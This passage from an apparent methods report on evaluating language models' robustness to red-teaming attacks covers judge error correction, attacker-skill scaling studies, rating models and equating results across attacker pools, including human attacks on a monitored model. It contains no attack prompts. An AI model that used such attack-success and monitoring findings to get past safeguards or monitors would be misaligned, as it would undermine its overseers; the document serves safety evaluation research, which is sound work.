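
*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem with ordinary exam questions. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between targets. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Assuming the same error rates for two models could produce a confident estimate that the worse one was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge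 separately on each model before assuming that its errors are the same.

Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the recorded rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This can greatly overestimate the success rate when attacks rarely succeed. About 45% of Gao's replies were harmful, and the classifier's precision on them was 0.835. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 1%, the classifier would record about 17%, and multiplying by 0.835 would still leave 14%. Precision therefore has to be measured on replies to the same attacks on the same target.

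A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which replies people label. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and reported that judges did little better than chance. For replies to unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on one Llama model and 58% on one Gemma model. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had flagged, so obvious refusals were mostly missing. The figures therefore overstate a judge's error rate across all replies in an evaluation, but they still show that its accuracy varies between targets.

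Missed successes are harder to find because they are mixed in with thousands of recorded failures. Suppose a judge records 50 successes and 10,000 failures, and people check a random 300 of the failures without finding a mistake. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of recorded failures that were actually successes is still about 1%. That would be 100 missed successes, twice as many as the judge recorded.

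False positives also build up over repeated tries. If a target never fails and the judge wrongly flags one reply in a thousand, 1,000 tries at each goal will produce at least one recorded success on 63% of goals. Schwinn and colleagues found that an attack based on many tries had the highest success rate in one comparison but the lowest after they corrected for precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per goal rather than stopping at the first. Biroli had people check a sample of replies from repeated attacks and found that 14% of those flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. Success grew with tries in a similar way under both judges, but the estimated level of robustness differed.

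### Adding the judge to the formula

In the version of the skill-minus-robustness formula with a floor and a ceiling, the FPR is the floor and the TPR is the ceiling. Each target needs its own pair:

chance of a recorded success = FPR + (TPR − FPR) / (1 + e^(−(s − r)))

The analyst fits this to all the attempts together with the human labels. The labelled attempts show how often the judge errs on each target, and the rest help estimate skill and robustness. Fitting everything together also carries uncertainty about the judge into the error bars for robustness.

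Without labels, a weak target and a lenient judge can look the same. Target D's recorded rate of 60% against attackers of skill 0 fits a robustness of 0 with the error rates in the table, but it also fits a robustness of −0.4 with a perfect judge. Much weaker attackers would help distinguish the two. At a skill of −3, their recorded rate would be 33% in the first case and 7% in the second. Deliberately harmless attempts would also help, provided that the replies resemble those to real attacks.

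When several judges work on one evaluation, the statistical model can also estimate each judge's severity, as in the histotechnology exam. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this for nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each language model's severity on that scale. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), meaning they needed more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

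If this also holds for judging attacks, replacing a judge with a newer model could make every target appear more robust. Having both judges score some of the same replies would reveal the shift. But one severity value per judge may not be enough, because the models' ratings in the study also depended on question order and the group a comment targeted.

### Refusing everything and failing at the task

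A target can have a low success rate without being good at recognising attacks. One way is to refuse anything that sounds sensitive. Stanford AIMS Lab considers such refusals partly irrelevant to robustness and recommends including harmless requests in the evaluation, in the same way that a diagnostic test needs checking on healthy people. These two invented models show why:

| Model | Complies with harmful requests | Complies with harmless requests | Gap in log-odds |
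|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 5% | 95% | 5.9 |
| Cautious | 1% | 60% | 5.0 |

The cautious model is about 1.7 units more robust, and this estimate is correct because blanket refusal does stop attacks. But the cautious model is worse than the selective one at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the selective model were made stricter until it also complied with only 1% of harmful requests, and its log-odds of answering harmful and harmless requests fell equally, it would still answer 78% of the harmless ones. Harmless requests therefore need a separate estimate alongside robustness, especially since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

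Mislabelled prompts reward excessive refusal, because a target that refuses everything gets a perfect score even if some of the prompts are acceptable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and found that complying would clearly violate the relevant policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

A target may also try to do the harmful task and be unable to. Wan and colleagues distinguish between complying with a request and producing something that could cause harm. Their human reader counted instructions for weapons or hacking as a success even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. Schwinn and colleagues likewise labelled malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. Under a stricter criterion that requires a working result, the chance of success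 is a product:

chance of harm = chance of complying × chance that the result works

Suppose a weak model complies with 40% of requests but only 5% of its results work, while a strong model complies with 5% of requests and 80% of its results work. The chance of harm is then 2% for the weak model and 4% for the strong one. The weak model looks 0.7 units more robust when judged by harm, but 2.5 units less robust when judged by compliance. Both measures are valid, but if a developer upgraded the weak model so that 80% of its results worked, without changing how often it complied, the chance of harm would rise from 2% to 32%, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the safety training had stopped working.

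Judges can record separately whether the target complied and whether the result would work. The second judgment can require expertise. Wan and colleagues note that someone with programming experience can assess code but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. When expert checking is too expensive, evaluators can give the target harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If a model can't write a working harmless program of the same kind, its failure to write a malicious one is weak evidence that it is robust.

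## How well the skill-minus-robustness model fits real attacks

Even with careful logging and judging, the skill-minus-robustness formula may not fit the results. It predicts that one number per attacker and one per target are enough to explain the success rate of every pairing. With 20 attackers and 20 targets, the formula has only 39 free numbers to fit 400 success rates, so it could fail in many places. AI attackers provide a cleaner test than people do because researchers can run the same attacker against every target.

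### Over 600 pairings of attackers and targets

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports what appears to be the largest test of this kind. Its February 2026 revision covers over 600 pairings of AI attackers with 29 targets. Each attacker pursued 50 goals with up to 25 attempts per goal, and a goal counted as achieved if any attempt succeeded. For each pairing, the researchers kept the highest success rate among four attack methods.

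An earlier version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covers 27 models and two attack methods, and describes the set-up in more detail. The researchers removed the attacker models' safety training, because a model that refuses to attack would otherwise look unskilled. They gave every target the same cautious system message and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the replies.

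The study doesn't estimate skill and robustness from the attack results. Instead, it uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, as a stand-in for both. The researchers converted each score to log-odds and defined the capability gap as the attacker's value minus the target's. An attacker that scores 62% is about one unit ahead of a target that scores 38%. For each target, they then fitted a line:

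log-odds of success = k × capability gap + b

The slope k describes how much a more capable attacker gains against that target, and b is the log-odds of success when the two are equally capable. On the median curve, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79, which gives:

| Capability gap | Log-odds of success | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (target ahead) | −2.52 | 7% |
| 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| +1 (attacker ahead) | 0.94 | 72% |

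The capabilities of both the attacker and the target predicted attack success well. In the earlier version, the rank correlation between attackers' MMLU-Pro scores and their average success rates was above 0.84. As targets became more capable, the highest success rate that any attacker reached against them fell slowly at first, then quickly once the targets were about as capable as the strongest attacker. An S-shaped curve explained 80% of the variance in those rates, excluding outliers.

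The four outliers were early Llama models (Llama 2 in three sizes and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) that resisted attacks far better than their capability suggests. At a gap of zero, the fitted success rate is 2% for the smallest Llama 2 and 95% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Panfilov and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training, which MMLU-Pro doesn't measure. The median curve leaves out the four outliers, so it describes a typical target in the study and could be badly wrong for any particular one.

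MMLU-Pro is a better stand-in for skill than for robustness, but it is an imperfect measure of skill too. Attackers had to write their prompts in a set format, and an attack counted as failed if they didn't. Some of the weakest attackers may therefore have scored badly because they couldn't follow instructions. Attack success also correlated more strongly with scores on the social science sections than on the science and engineering ones, which suggests that persuasion matters. An attacker that is unusually persuasive for its overall score would do better than the curve predicts.

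### A forecast about human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues use the median curve to predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They treat a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. On the revised curve, this person would achieve 31% of goals against a target with the same score, 11% against a target that scores 95%, and 0.7% against one that scores 99%.

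The study included no human attackers, so it doesn't show where people belong on the curve. A test score may not reflect their skill, because someone who is very good at manipulating chatbots may know little chemistry or law. To place people on the curve, researchers would need them to attack some of the same targets as the AI attackers. They could then estimate each person's skill from the results, without a test score.

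The forecast also depends on how one defines the capability gap. Panfilov and colleagues tried four definitions. The logarithm of the ratio between the two scores fitted slightly better than the difference in log-odds, explaining 66% of the variance on average compared with 64%. The two definitions give very different gaps when the target scores near the top of the test. A target with a perfect score is infinitely far ahead of the human in log-odds, but only 0.11 ahead by the logarithm of the ratio. Even with a slope of 3, a lead of 0.11 would lower the human's log-odds of success by only 0.3. The researchers prefer log-odds because they expect it to describe strong models better, which is plausible, but their data can't yet confirm it. If the logarithm of the ratio is used instead, most of the predicted decline disappears.

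Real attackers' skill is also unlikely to stay fixed. As the researchers acknowledge, people reuse tricks that worked on earlier goals, and a better attack method shifts the whole curve in the attacker's favour. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth found that, on every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained from adversarial training, although larger models might eventually favour defence. Attackers in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest still produced 157,308 breaks of recent models. The forecast's direction may be right, but its percentages deserve little weight.

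### Do attackers gain equally against every target?

Under the skill-minus-robustness formula, a given increase in attacker skill raises the log-odds of success by the same amount against every target. If MMLU-Pro measured skill perfectly, every target in the study would have the same slope. But the fitted slopes range from 0.92 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 2.31 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. One extra unit of attacker capability multiplies the odds of success by 2.5 against o3-mini and by 10 against the Qwen model.

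Some of this spread probably comes from the method. With 50 goals, the lowest success rate above zero is 2%. The researchers replaced rates of 0% with 1% to keep the log-odds finite, and treated rates of 100% similarly. Two attackers with very different chances of breaking a robust target can therefore both be assigned 1%, which flattens that target's slope. The slopes for the three Llama 2 models, the hardest targets for their capability, are all between 0.97 and 1.18. The slopes are also uncertain because each line is fitted to fewer than about 25 attackers.

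The fitted lines leave about a third of the variance within each target unexplained. Some of this is due to chance, and some must come from attackers that are better or worse than their test scores suggest. Such attackers are consistent with the formula, because they would beat or miss their predictions by the same amount against every target. An attacker that did better than predicted against some targets and worse against others would contradict it. Replacing the test scores with a separate skill estimate for each attacker would show how common this is.

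The attack methods provide more direct evidence. In the earlier version, the PAIR method had the higher success rate in 490 pairings and the Crescendo method in 83. The researchers ran Crescendo on only some of the pairings, so these totals understate how competitive it was. With a similar number of attempts, Crescendo was worse overall but tended to do better against the best-safeguarded targets. The ranking of attackers therefore depends on the target if an attacker is defined as an AI model together with its method, as it should be when methods differ this much.

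This dependence doesn't show in the main results because they include only the best method for each pairing. That is a sensible way to represent an attacker who can try several methods, but it also makes the additive formula appear to fit better than it would if each method had its own row in the data.

### When a crossover defeats a single number

Different slopes can change the order of two targets, and so can attackers with different specialities. Suppose each attacker is good against a different target:

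| | Target F | Target G |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Attacker 2 | 27% | 73% |

With equal numbers of attempts, the best additive fit gives F and G the same robustness and predicts a 50% success rate for every pairing, which is wrong by 23 percentage points in all four cases. If attacker 1 makes 80% of the attempts on each target, the fit rates G as 1.1 units more robust than F, and if attacker 2 does, the ranking reverses by the same margin. Estimating skill doesn't correct this, because both attackers succeed half of the time and therefore get the same skill. The robustness comparison still depends on the attacker pool, which joint estimation was supposed to prevent.

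The additive formula can be tested with any two attackers and two targets. If it holds, the log-odds against the first target minus the log-odds against the second is the same for both attackers. This difference was 1 for both the experts and the novices who attacked A and B. Here it is 2 for attacker 1 and −2 for attacker 2.

The third Nova tournament fails this test. The strongest attacker's log-odds were 0.9 lower against the first-placed target than against the second-placed one, while the third-ranked attacker's were 2.0 higher. These differences are 2.9 apart, with a standard error of about 0.8. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even allowing for the ten pairs of attackers one could have picked, but a steeper slope for the second-placed target may be enough to explain the crossover.

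### Cycles and ratings with more than one number

Game players also sometimes can't be ranked by strength. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any game.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found such a cycle among programs that play the board game Go. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a "value network" to judge positions and the other a "policy network" to suggest moves. The third was an older program called Zen. The researchers fitted ordinary Elo ratings and an extended version to results from eight programs, including these three:

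| Result | Actual rate | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups. More data wouldn't have helped, because under Elo the log-odds of winning around any loop of three players must add up to zero: (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0. In the actual results, all three log-odds are positive, so they can't add up to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo can exactly reproduce a set of win probabilities if and only if the log-odds around every loop of three players add up to zero.

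Their extension, multidimensional Elo, gives each player two more numbers, x and y:

log-odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

The extra term can represent a cycle. For example, rock, scissors and paper could all have ratings of 0, with the pairs (2, 0) for rock, (−1, 1.73) for scissors and (−1, −1.73) for paper. The extra term is then 3.46 for rock against scissors, scissors against paper and paper against rock, so the first named in each matchup wins 97% of the time. More pairs of numbers can represent more complicated patterns. The extended ratings were bound to fit the Go results at least as well as Elo did, since they had more numbers to adjust, but getting all three favourites right with one extra pair per program is still a good result.

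Attackers don't attack each other, so a loop of three can't occur in attack records. The smallest possible loop has two attackers and two targets, and checking whether it adds up to zero is the same as the test for crossovers. The simplest extension for attack data gives each attacker a style u and each target a matching weakness v:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − r + u × v

The extended formula fits the example with F and G perfectly if both skills and both robustness values are 0, u is +1 for attacker 1 and −1 for attacker 2, and v is +1 for F and −1 for G. But it could have fitted any four percentages, so this fit is not evidence that the formula is right. The formula needs about twice as many numbers as the additive one, so it's only worth trying when many attackers have been tested on many of the same targets. It also makes a target's r harder to interpret, because r then describes resistance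 to an attacker with a style of 0, who may not exist.

### Ranking targets without a single scale

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose Nash averaging, a way to rank competitors when there are cycles. Two imaginary players each pick a mix of competitors, trying to beat the other's mix. Each competitor's score is its average log-odds of winning against the mix that neither player can improve on. One advantage is that adding a copy of a competitor doesn't change the scores. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Adding a second copy of C puts B first under a plain average, but Nash averaging still reports a tie.

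Applied to attacks, the method would concentrate on the attackers that matter most and ignore those that add nothing. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises it because it can give some tasks no weight, which the paper calls "adversarial task selection". This matters less in red teaming, where attackers choose what works. But the method assumes that attackers pick their mix without knowing which target they will face. In the example with F and G, it mixes the two attackers evenly, which gives a 50% success rate against each target. A criminal who knows the target and can copy either attacker's approach would succeed 73% of the time. The scores can also jump after a small change in the data, which is a serious problem when success rates are low and noisy.

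Voting is another option. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a system that treats each Atari game as a voter who ranks AI agents by their scores. In a red-teaming contest, each attacker could similarly rank the targets from hardest to easiest. This removes attacker skill from the comparison, because each ranking compares results by the same attacker. In the third Nova tournament, the second-placed target would win this vote by three to two, even though attackers had a higher average success rate against it. The drawback is that every vote counts equally. One of the three votes comes from an attacker who succeeded in six of 200 conversations with one target and none with the other, yet it counts as much as the vote of the strongest attacker, whose success rates differed by 21 points.

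### An easy case for single ratings

One number per competitor works well when competitors differ mainly in how good they are rather than in what they are good at. An early example from machine learning is a set of tournaments in *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) between generators, which produce images, and discriminators, which try to tell generated images from real ones. A generator won whenever a discriminator got an image wrong. As in red teaming, each side played only against the other, and the researchers rated both sides together with a version of Glicko.

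One tournament used 20 saved versions of a generator and a discriminator from a single training run. When the researchers left out matches between versions from distant points in training, generators from different stages faced different opponents, and their average win rates stopped tracking their progress. Their skill ratings still tracked it. Joint estimation is meant to correct for differences in opponents in this way, but this was an easy test because versions from a single run differ mostly in how much training they have had. There is more variation among attackers that use different methods and among targets from different developers.

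Olsson and colleagues included real images in every match so that a discriminator couldn't get a top rating by calling everything fake. In red teaming, including harmless requests similarly keeps a model from getting a top rating by refusing everything.

### Checking the fit

An evaluator can check the additive formula by hiding some pairings, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the success rates of the hidden ones. The evaluator should hide all of a pairing's attempts, because any left visible would give a good estimate of its success rate. Suppose we hide attacker 1's attempts on G in the crossover example. Attacker 1 is two units better than attacker 2 against F, and attacker 2 breaks G 73% of the time, so the formula predicts that attacker 1 will break G 95% of the time. The actual rate is 27%, so a guess of 50% would have been much closer.

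One baseline for the hidden predictions is each target's average success rate across all attackers. If the additive formula does no better than this, estimating skill has added nothing. If the formula with styles and weaknesses predicts hidden pairings better than the additive one, the interactions are probably real. Only the hidden pairings count in these comparisons, because a model with more parameters will always fit the visible ones at least as well.

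Predicting results for a hidden target is too easy when closely related models stay in the data. Leaving out whole model families is a harder and more useful test. Panfilov and colleagues did this when they used the average curve for Qwen 2.5 models to predict attack success against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, and the curve closely matched the results. The curve for Llama 3 models lay further to the right, so attackers needed a larger capability advantage to do equally well. A curve from one developer's models therefore predicts results for some other developers' models but not all.

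Residuals, the differences between observed and predicted results, can show why a prediction failed. For a pairing with n independent attempts and a predicted chance p, the standardised residual is

(observed successes − np) / √(np(1 − p))

If the formula is right, about 95% of these values should be between −2 and 2, as long as the pairings have enough expected successes. With 100 attempts and a predicted rate of 30%, 45 successes give a value of 3.3. Sending the same prompt many times makes results more variable than this calculation assumes, so large values should be more common even when the formula is right.

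Patterns in the residuals matter more than any single residual. If strong attackers do better than predicted against a target and weak attackers do worse, the target probably has a steep slope. If everyone who uses one attack method does unusually well against one developer's models, the method probably exploits something those models share. Residuals that grow over the course of a contest suggest that attackers are learning or that someone has changed the target.

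Evaluators can also look for groups they haven't thought of. Balduzzi and colleagues subtract each competitor's average skill and each task's average difficulty, then use a singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in what is left. This technique splits a table into a sum of products like u × v, ordered by how much each explains. It finds patterns even in pure noise, so evaluators should simulate data from the additive formula several hundred times to see how strong the patterns that arise by chance are.

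The most practical check is often to estimate each target's robustness separately for each type of attack. A single number per target is a reasonable summary if the targets come out in roughly the same order every time, but not if the order changes by more than estimation error would explain. This check requires labelling each attempt by attack type. Evaluators should choose the labels before looking at the results, because otherwise they could divide the attempts in a way that makes a favourite target look good.

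### One number or a profile

People choosing a model want a single ranking, and a single number also makes the best use of scarce data. If 20 of 1,000 attempts against a target succeed, the standard error of its log-odds is about 0.22. If the attempts and successes are spread evenly over five types of attack, each type has four successes and a standard error of about 0.5. With five imprecise numbers, readers may see strengths and weaknesses that don't exist, and every vendor can advertise the number on which its model does best.

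A single number, on the other hand, depends on how common each type of attack is. Consider two invented targets and an attacker with a skill of 0. The uneven target has a robustness of 4 against attempts to extract forbidden text and 1 against attempts to hijack an agent. The even target has a robustness of 2 against both:

| Success rate | Uneven target | Even target |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden text | 2% | 12% |
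| Agent hijacking | 27% | 12% |
| 80% text, 20% hijacking | 7% | 12% |
| Half of each | 14% | 12% |
| Attacker picks the better type | 27% | 12% |

The uneven target does better than the even one if most attacks are about text, slightly worse if the attack types are equally common, and much worse if attackers can choose the type. A ranking by average robustness would favour the uneven target in every case, because its average is 2.5 and the even target's is 2. A company that uses the model only as a chatbot should also prefer the uneven target, but a company that lets the model read emails and take actions should not, so no single number can rank the targets correctly for both.

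Profiles can also distinguish results with different causes. The minimal defence that Shen and colleagues tested got its perfect score without blocking anything, while a third-party defence got the same score by blocking every attack itself. A buyer planning to put either defence in front of a less cautious model would need to know this.

The evidence so far favours a profile over a single number when the attacks are varied. Methods and targets interact in Panfilov's data, the Nova targets crossed over, and the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied took at least two factors to explain. For a narrow evaluation with one kind of attack, a single number may be enough if it predicts hidden pairings well.

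A random-effects model offers a middle ground between pooling all types of attack and analysing each one separately. It can give each target an overall robustness plus an adjustment for each type of attack, and pull the adjustments towards zero when there is little data. Evaluators could then report a target's overall robustness alongside its robustness to the type of attack it resists least, since a well-informed attacker would start there.

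Using a target's lowest robustness estimate exaggerates its weakness, just as picking the best of several variants exaggerates a leaderboard score. If a target is equally robust to five types of attack and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the lowest estimate will be about 0.6 units below the true value on average. Shrinking the adjustments towards zero reduces this bias. Retesting the target on the attack type with the lowest estimate, and using only the new result, removes it.

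## Comparing models across attacker pools and releases

Developers want to know whether a new release resists attacks better than the previous one. The simplest test is to have the same people attack both releases in random order. Often this is no longer possible, because a different attacker pool tested the old release months ago and the developer has since withdrawn that release. Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers in different years. They solve it with equating, a family of methods that put the results of two tests on one scale.

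### Two exams with questions in common

Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, imagines a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 to 30 in a year. Both the questions and the students have changed, so the rise could come from easier questions, better students or both.

Questions that appear in both years help tell these apart. In another of Kolen's examples, group A averages 72 out of 100 on one version of a test, and group B averages 77 on another. On the twenty questions that appear in both versions, group A answers 65% correctly and group B answers 75%. Group B is ten points better on identical questions but only five points better overall, so its version was probably about five points harder. Kolen warns that this is a considerable simplification and that a real equating method might lead to the opposite conclusion.

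In attack data, the attackers are the students and the releases are the versions of the test. A reference target that both pools attack does the job of the shared questions. Suppose an older pool attacked reference target C and release A, and a newer pool attacked C and release B:

| Pool | Success against C | Success against the release | Release's robustness above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | A: 30% | 0.85 |
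| Newer | 70% | B: 40% | 1.25 |

Using C as the common reference, B is 0.4 log-odds units more robust than A. B's raw attack success rate is higher because it faced the newer pool, which also did better than the older pool against C, by 0.85 in log-odds. The formula predicts that the older pool would have broken B 22% of the time, compared with 30% for A, and that the newer pool would have broken A 50% of the time, compared with 40% for B.

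*Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) divides equating with item response theory into three steps: choosing a design, putting the estimates on a common scale and converting the test scores. Robustness estimates require only the first two, because there is no exam score to convert.

The result depends on four success rates, each with its own sampling error. With 200 independent attempts in each pairing, the standard error of B's advantage is 0.30, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. A gap of this size would need about 410 attempts in each pairing, or 1,640 in total, to be statistically significant. Keeping the old release available for testing would greatly reduce that number, because the newer pool could then attack both A and B, and about 190 attempts on each, or 380 in total, would be enough.

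### Why average rates are not enough

The calculation assumes that everyone in a pool has the same skill. Suppose instead that the older pool consisted of two equally sized groups, with skills of 2 and −2. It would still break C, whose robustness is 0, half of the time. It would break A 30% of the time if A's robustness were about 1.7, because the strong group would succeed in 57% of attempts and the weak group in 2%. If everyone in the newer pool still had the same skill, A would then be more robust than B, even though all four success rates in the table are unchanged.

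Averaging over attackers with different skills shrinks the log-odds gap between two targets, and a wider spread of skills shrinks it more. Two pools with different spreads can therefore give different gaps for the same two targets. Keeping each attacker's results separate avoids this. In the example, the strong group's log-odds fall from 2 to 0.3 between C and A, and the weak group's fall from −2 to −3.7, so both groups show the full gap of 1.7.

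If each person made only a few attempts, a random-effects model can estimate the spread of skills instead of each person's skill. It should give each pool its own average and spread, because a single distribution for everyone would attribute part of the difference in skill between pools to the targets.

### Choosing a reference target

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) gives six requirements for equating two tests, which real tests rarely meet in full. The tests should measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. Test-takers of any given ability should have no reason to prefer one test. The conversion between scores should be the same whichever group supplies the data, and converting from the second test to the first should exactly reverse the conversion from the first to the second.

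For attacks, "the same conditions" means the same attempt limit, instructions, filters and judge. Moses also mentions conditions that a test developer can't fully control, such as what is at stake and why people take part. A pool competing for prizes may try harder than one paid by the hour, and the extra effort will be included in a joint model's skill estimates. This biases the comparison between releases little if the attackers try equally hard against the reference target, C, and the new release. If they try less hard against C, the new release will look less robust than it is.

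An analyst can easily check the requirement about groups by estimating the gap between C and B separately for the stronger and weaker halves of the attacker pool. If the two gaps differ by more than chance would explain, the conversion depends on who attacks.

Kolen adds that the shared questions should be a "mini version" of the whole test. Suppose group A gets 70% of one type of question right and 80% of another, while group B gets 80% and 70%. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both groups average 75%. But if three quarters of the shared questions are of the first type, group A scores 72.5% on them and group B scores 77.5%, so B looks better even though the groups are equal. The same error would occur if one attacker pool were good at extracting forbidden text, the other were good at hijacking agents, and the reference target were a chatbot without tools.

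*equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, states the assumption behind this comparison, which is that the shared test removes every difference in ability between the groups. We can test that assumption with a second reference target. The newer pool's log-odds against C were 0.85 higher than the older pool's, so if the older pool broke another target, D, 20% of the time, the newer pool should break it about 37% of the time. If the newer pool also breaks D only 20% of the time, then either C has changed or the newer pool is better only against targets like C.

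Benton and Carroll (2025) compared 69 equating methods on 1,000 real exams in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*. They split each exam into two overlapping versions, gave these to different groups of candidates, and compared each method's score conversion with one based on everybody's answers. With 2,000 candidates per version and a quarter of each version shared, the best method's average error was 0.4% of the marks for randomly formed groups and 1.4% for groups that differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in ability. A simpler method's error for such groups was 6.5% when the versions shared 18% of their marks and 3.3% when they shared 40%.

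Equating is therefore most accurate when the two attacker pools are similar. Benton and Carroll consider methods based on the Rasch model a good default, which gives some support to the skill-minus-robustness formula. But their shared sections usually contained several questions, and a single reference target is like a shared section with only one. Evaluators should therefore use several reference targets if the two pools are likely to differ much.

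### How anchors drift

A reference target is one kind of anchor, meaning something that stays the same in both evaluations. Evaluators can also reuse attackers or prompts. Each of these anchors becomes less reliable over time:

| Anchor | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the newer release |
|---|---|---|
| The same people | They learn | Looks too weak |
| A frozen attacker model | Its attacks become outdated | Looks too strong |
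| Frozen prompts | Developers train on them | Looks too strong |
| A retained reference target | Attackers learn its weaknesses, or its vendor withdraws it | Looks too strong, or has no anchor |

Returning attackers are the most realistic anchor, but they get better with practice. If they have gained 0.5 in skill since the last evaluation, the newer of two equally robust releases will appear 0.5 less robust. The people who return may also be the ones who learned most. Having them attack an old target again would show how much they have improved.

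An attacker model with fixed weights, instructions and settings can't learn between evaluations, but it succeeds less often as targets improve. In 1,000 attempts, an attacker with skill 0 would break a target with robustness 3 about 47 times, one with robustness 5 about 7 times and one with robustness 7 about once. With so few successes, the robustness estimates for the last two targets would be very imprecise. Developers may also have trained newer targets on similar attacks, which would make those targets look more robust than they are against new attacks.

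*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how fixed attacks can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker finds. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to obey its operator's instructions when a user or a web page contradicts them. The trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, got a perfect score on an internal set of fixed attacks, up from 44% before training. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against GPT-5-Mini-R. The attacker's success rate began low and climbed during training.

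Frozen prompts lose their value as an anchor once developers train on them. Keeping the prompts secret helps, but the vendor of a hosted model can see every prompt sent to it, so this protection depends partly on the vendor agreeing not to train on them.

Vendors can withdraw or update hosted reference targets. Evaluators can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, though it may lack the filters that protect hosted systems. If nearly everyone breaks the model, evaluators learn little from it about differences in attacker skill. Attackers also share tricks that work on well-known models. If half of the newer pool's 0.85 advantage against C came from tricks that work only on C, B's advantage over A would disappear.

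Kolen recommends putting shared questions in about the same position in both tests, because position often affects difficulty. Similarly, attackers should attack the reference target at the same stage of each contest. If the older pool attacked C on its first day and the newer pool attacked it after two weeks of practice, comparing the pools through C would overstate the newer pool's skill.

Errors also accumulate when evaluators compare each release only with the one before. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.3 and the errors are independent, a chain of four comparisons has a standard error of 0.6. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on such chains too. Evaluators would shorten them by bringing back one old reference target every few releases.

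Using two anchors with opposite errors is safer than relying on either alone. Returning attackers tend to make a new release look too weak, and frozen prompts tend to make it look too strong. If both show an improvement of about one unit, the improvement is probably real. If they disagree, the true improvement is probably somewhere in between.

### 127 paid attackers and three systems

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people in the United States to attack three systems: GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Mini-R, and GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor that checks its replies. There were 19 types of task, such as getting the model to reveal a PIN. Each person attacked ten combinations of a system and a task type, and never got the same task type twice. The results were:

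| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success rate per task | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Per task, the training raised robustness by 1.45 in log-odds, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 1.9 if the tasks were independent. The monitor added 0.55, but its interval runs from slightly below 0 to 1.15, so its benefit is less certain.

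Attackers made 60% more attempts per task on GPT-5-Mini-R than on GPT-5-Mini, as one would expect if people stop once they succeed. The payment scheme probably also contributed. Each combination of task and model usually had 17 attackers, and the successful ones split a $510 bounty. At the average success rates, about six people would share the bounty on a GPT-5-Mini task and get about $83 each, while two people would share it on a GPT-5-Mini-R task and get about $255 each. Guo and colleagues chose this scheme to encourage effort on hard tasks, and it means the more robust systems faced more persistent attackers.

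The size of the monitor's benefit depends on how one counts attempts. Dividing the number of broken tasks by the total number of attempts gives success rates of 1.1%, 0.22% and 0.16%. These are lower than the published rates per attempt, perhaps because some people succeeded several times on one task or because the published figures average the rates of individual tasks. The monitor's benefit in log-odds is 0.3 using the calculated rates and about 0.7 using the published ones. The training's benefit is between 1.3 and 1.6 on all three measures.

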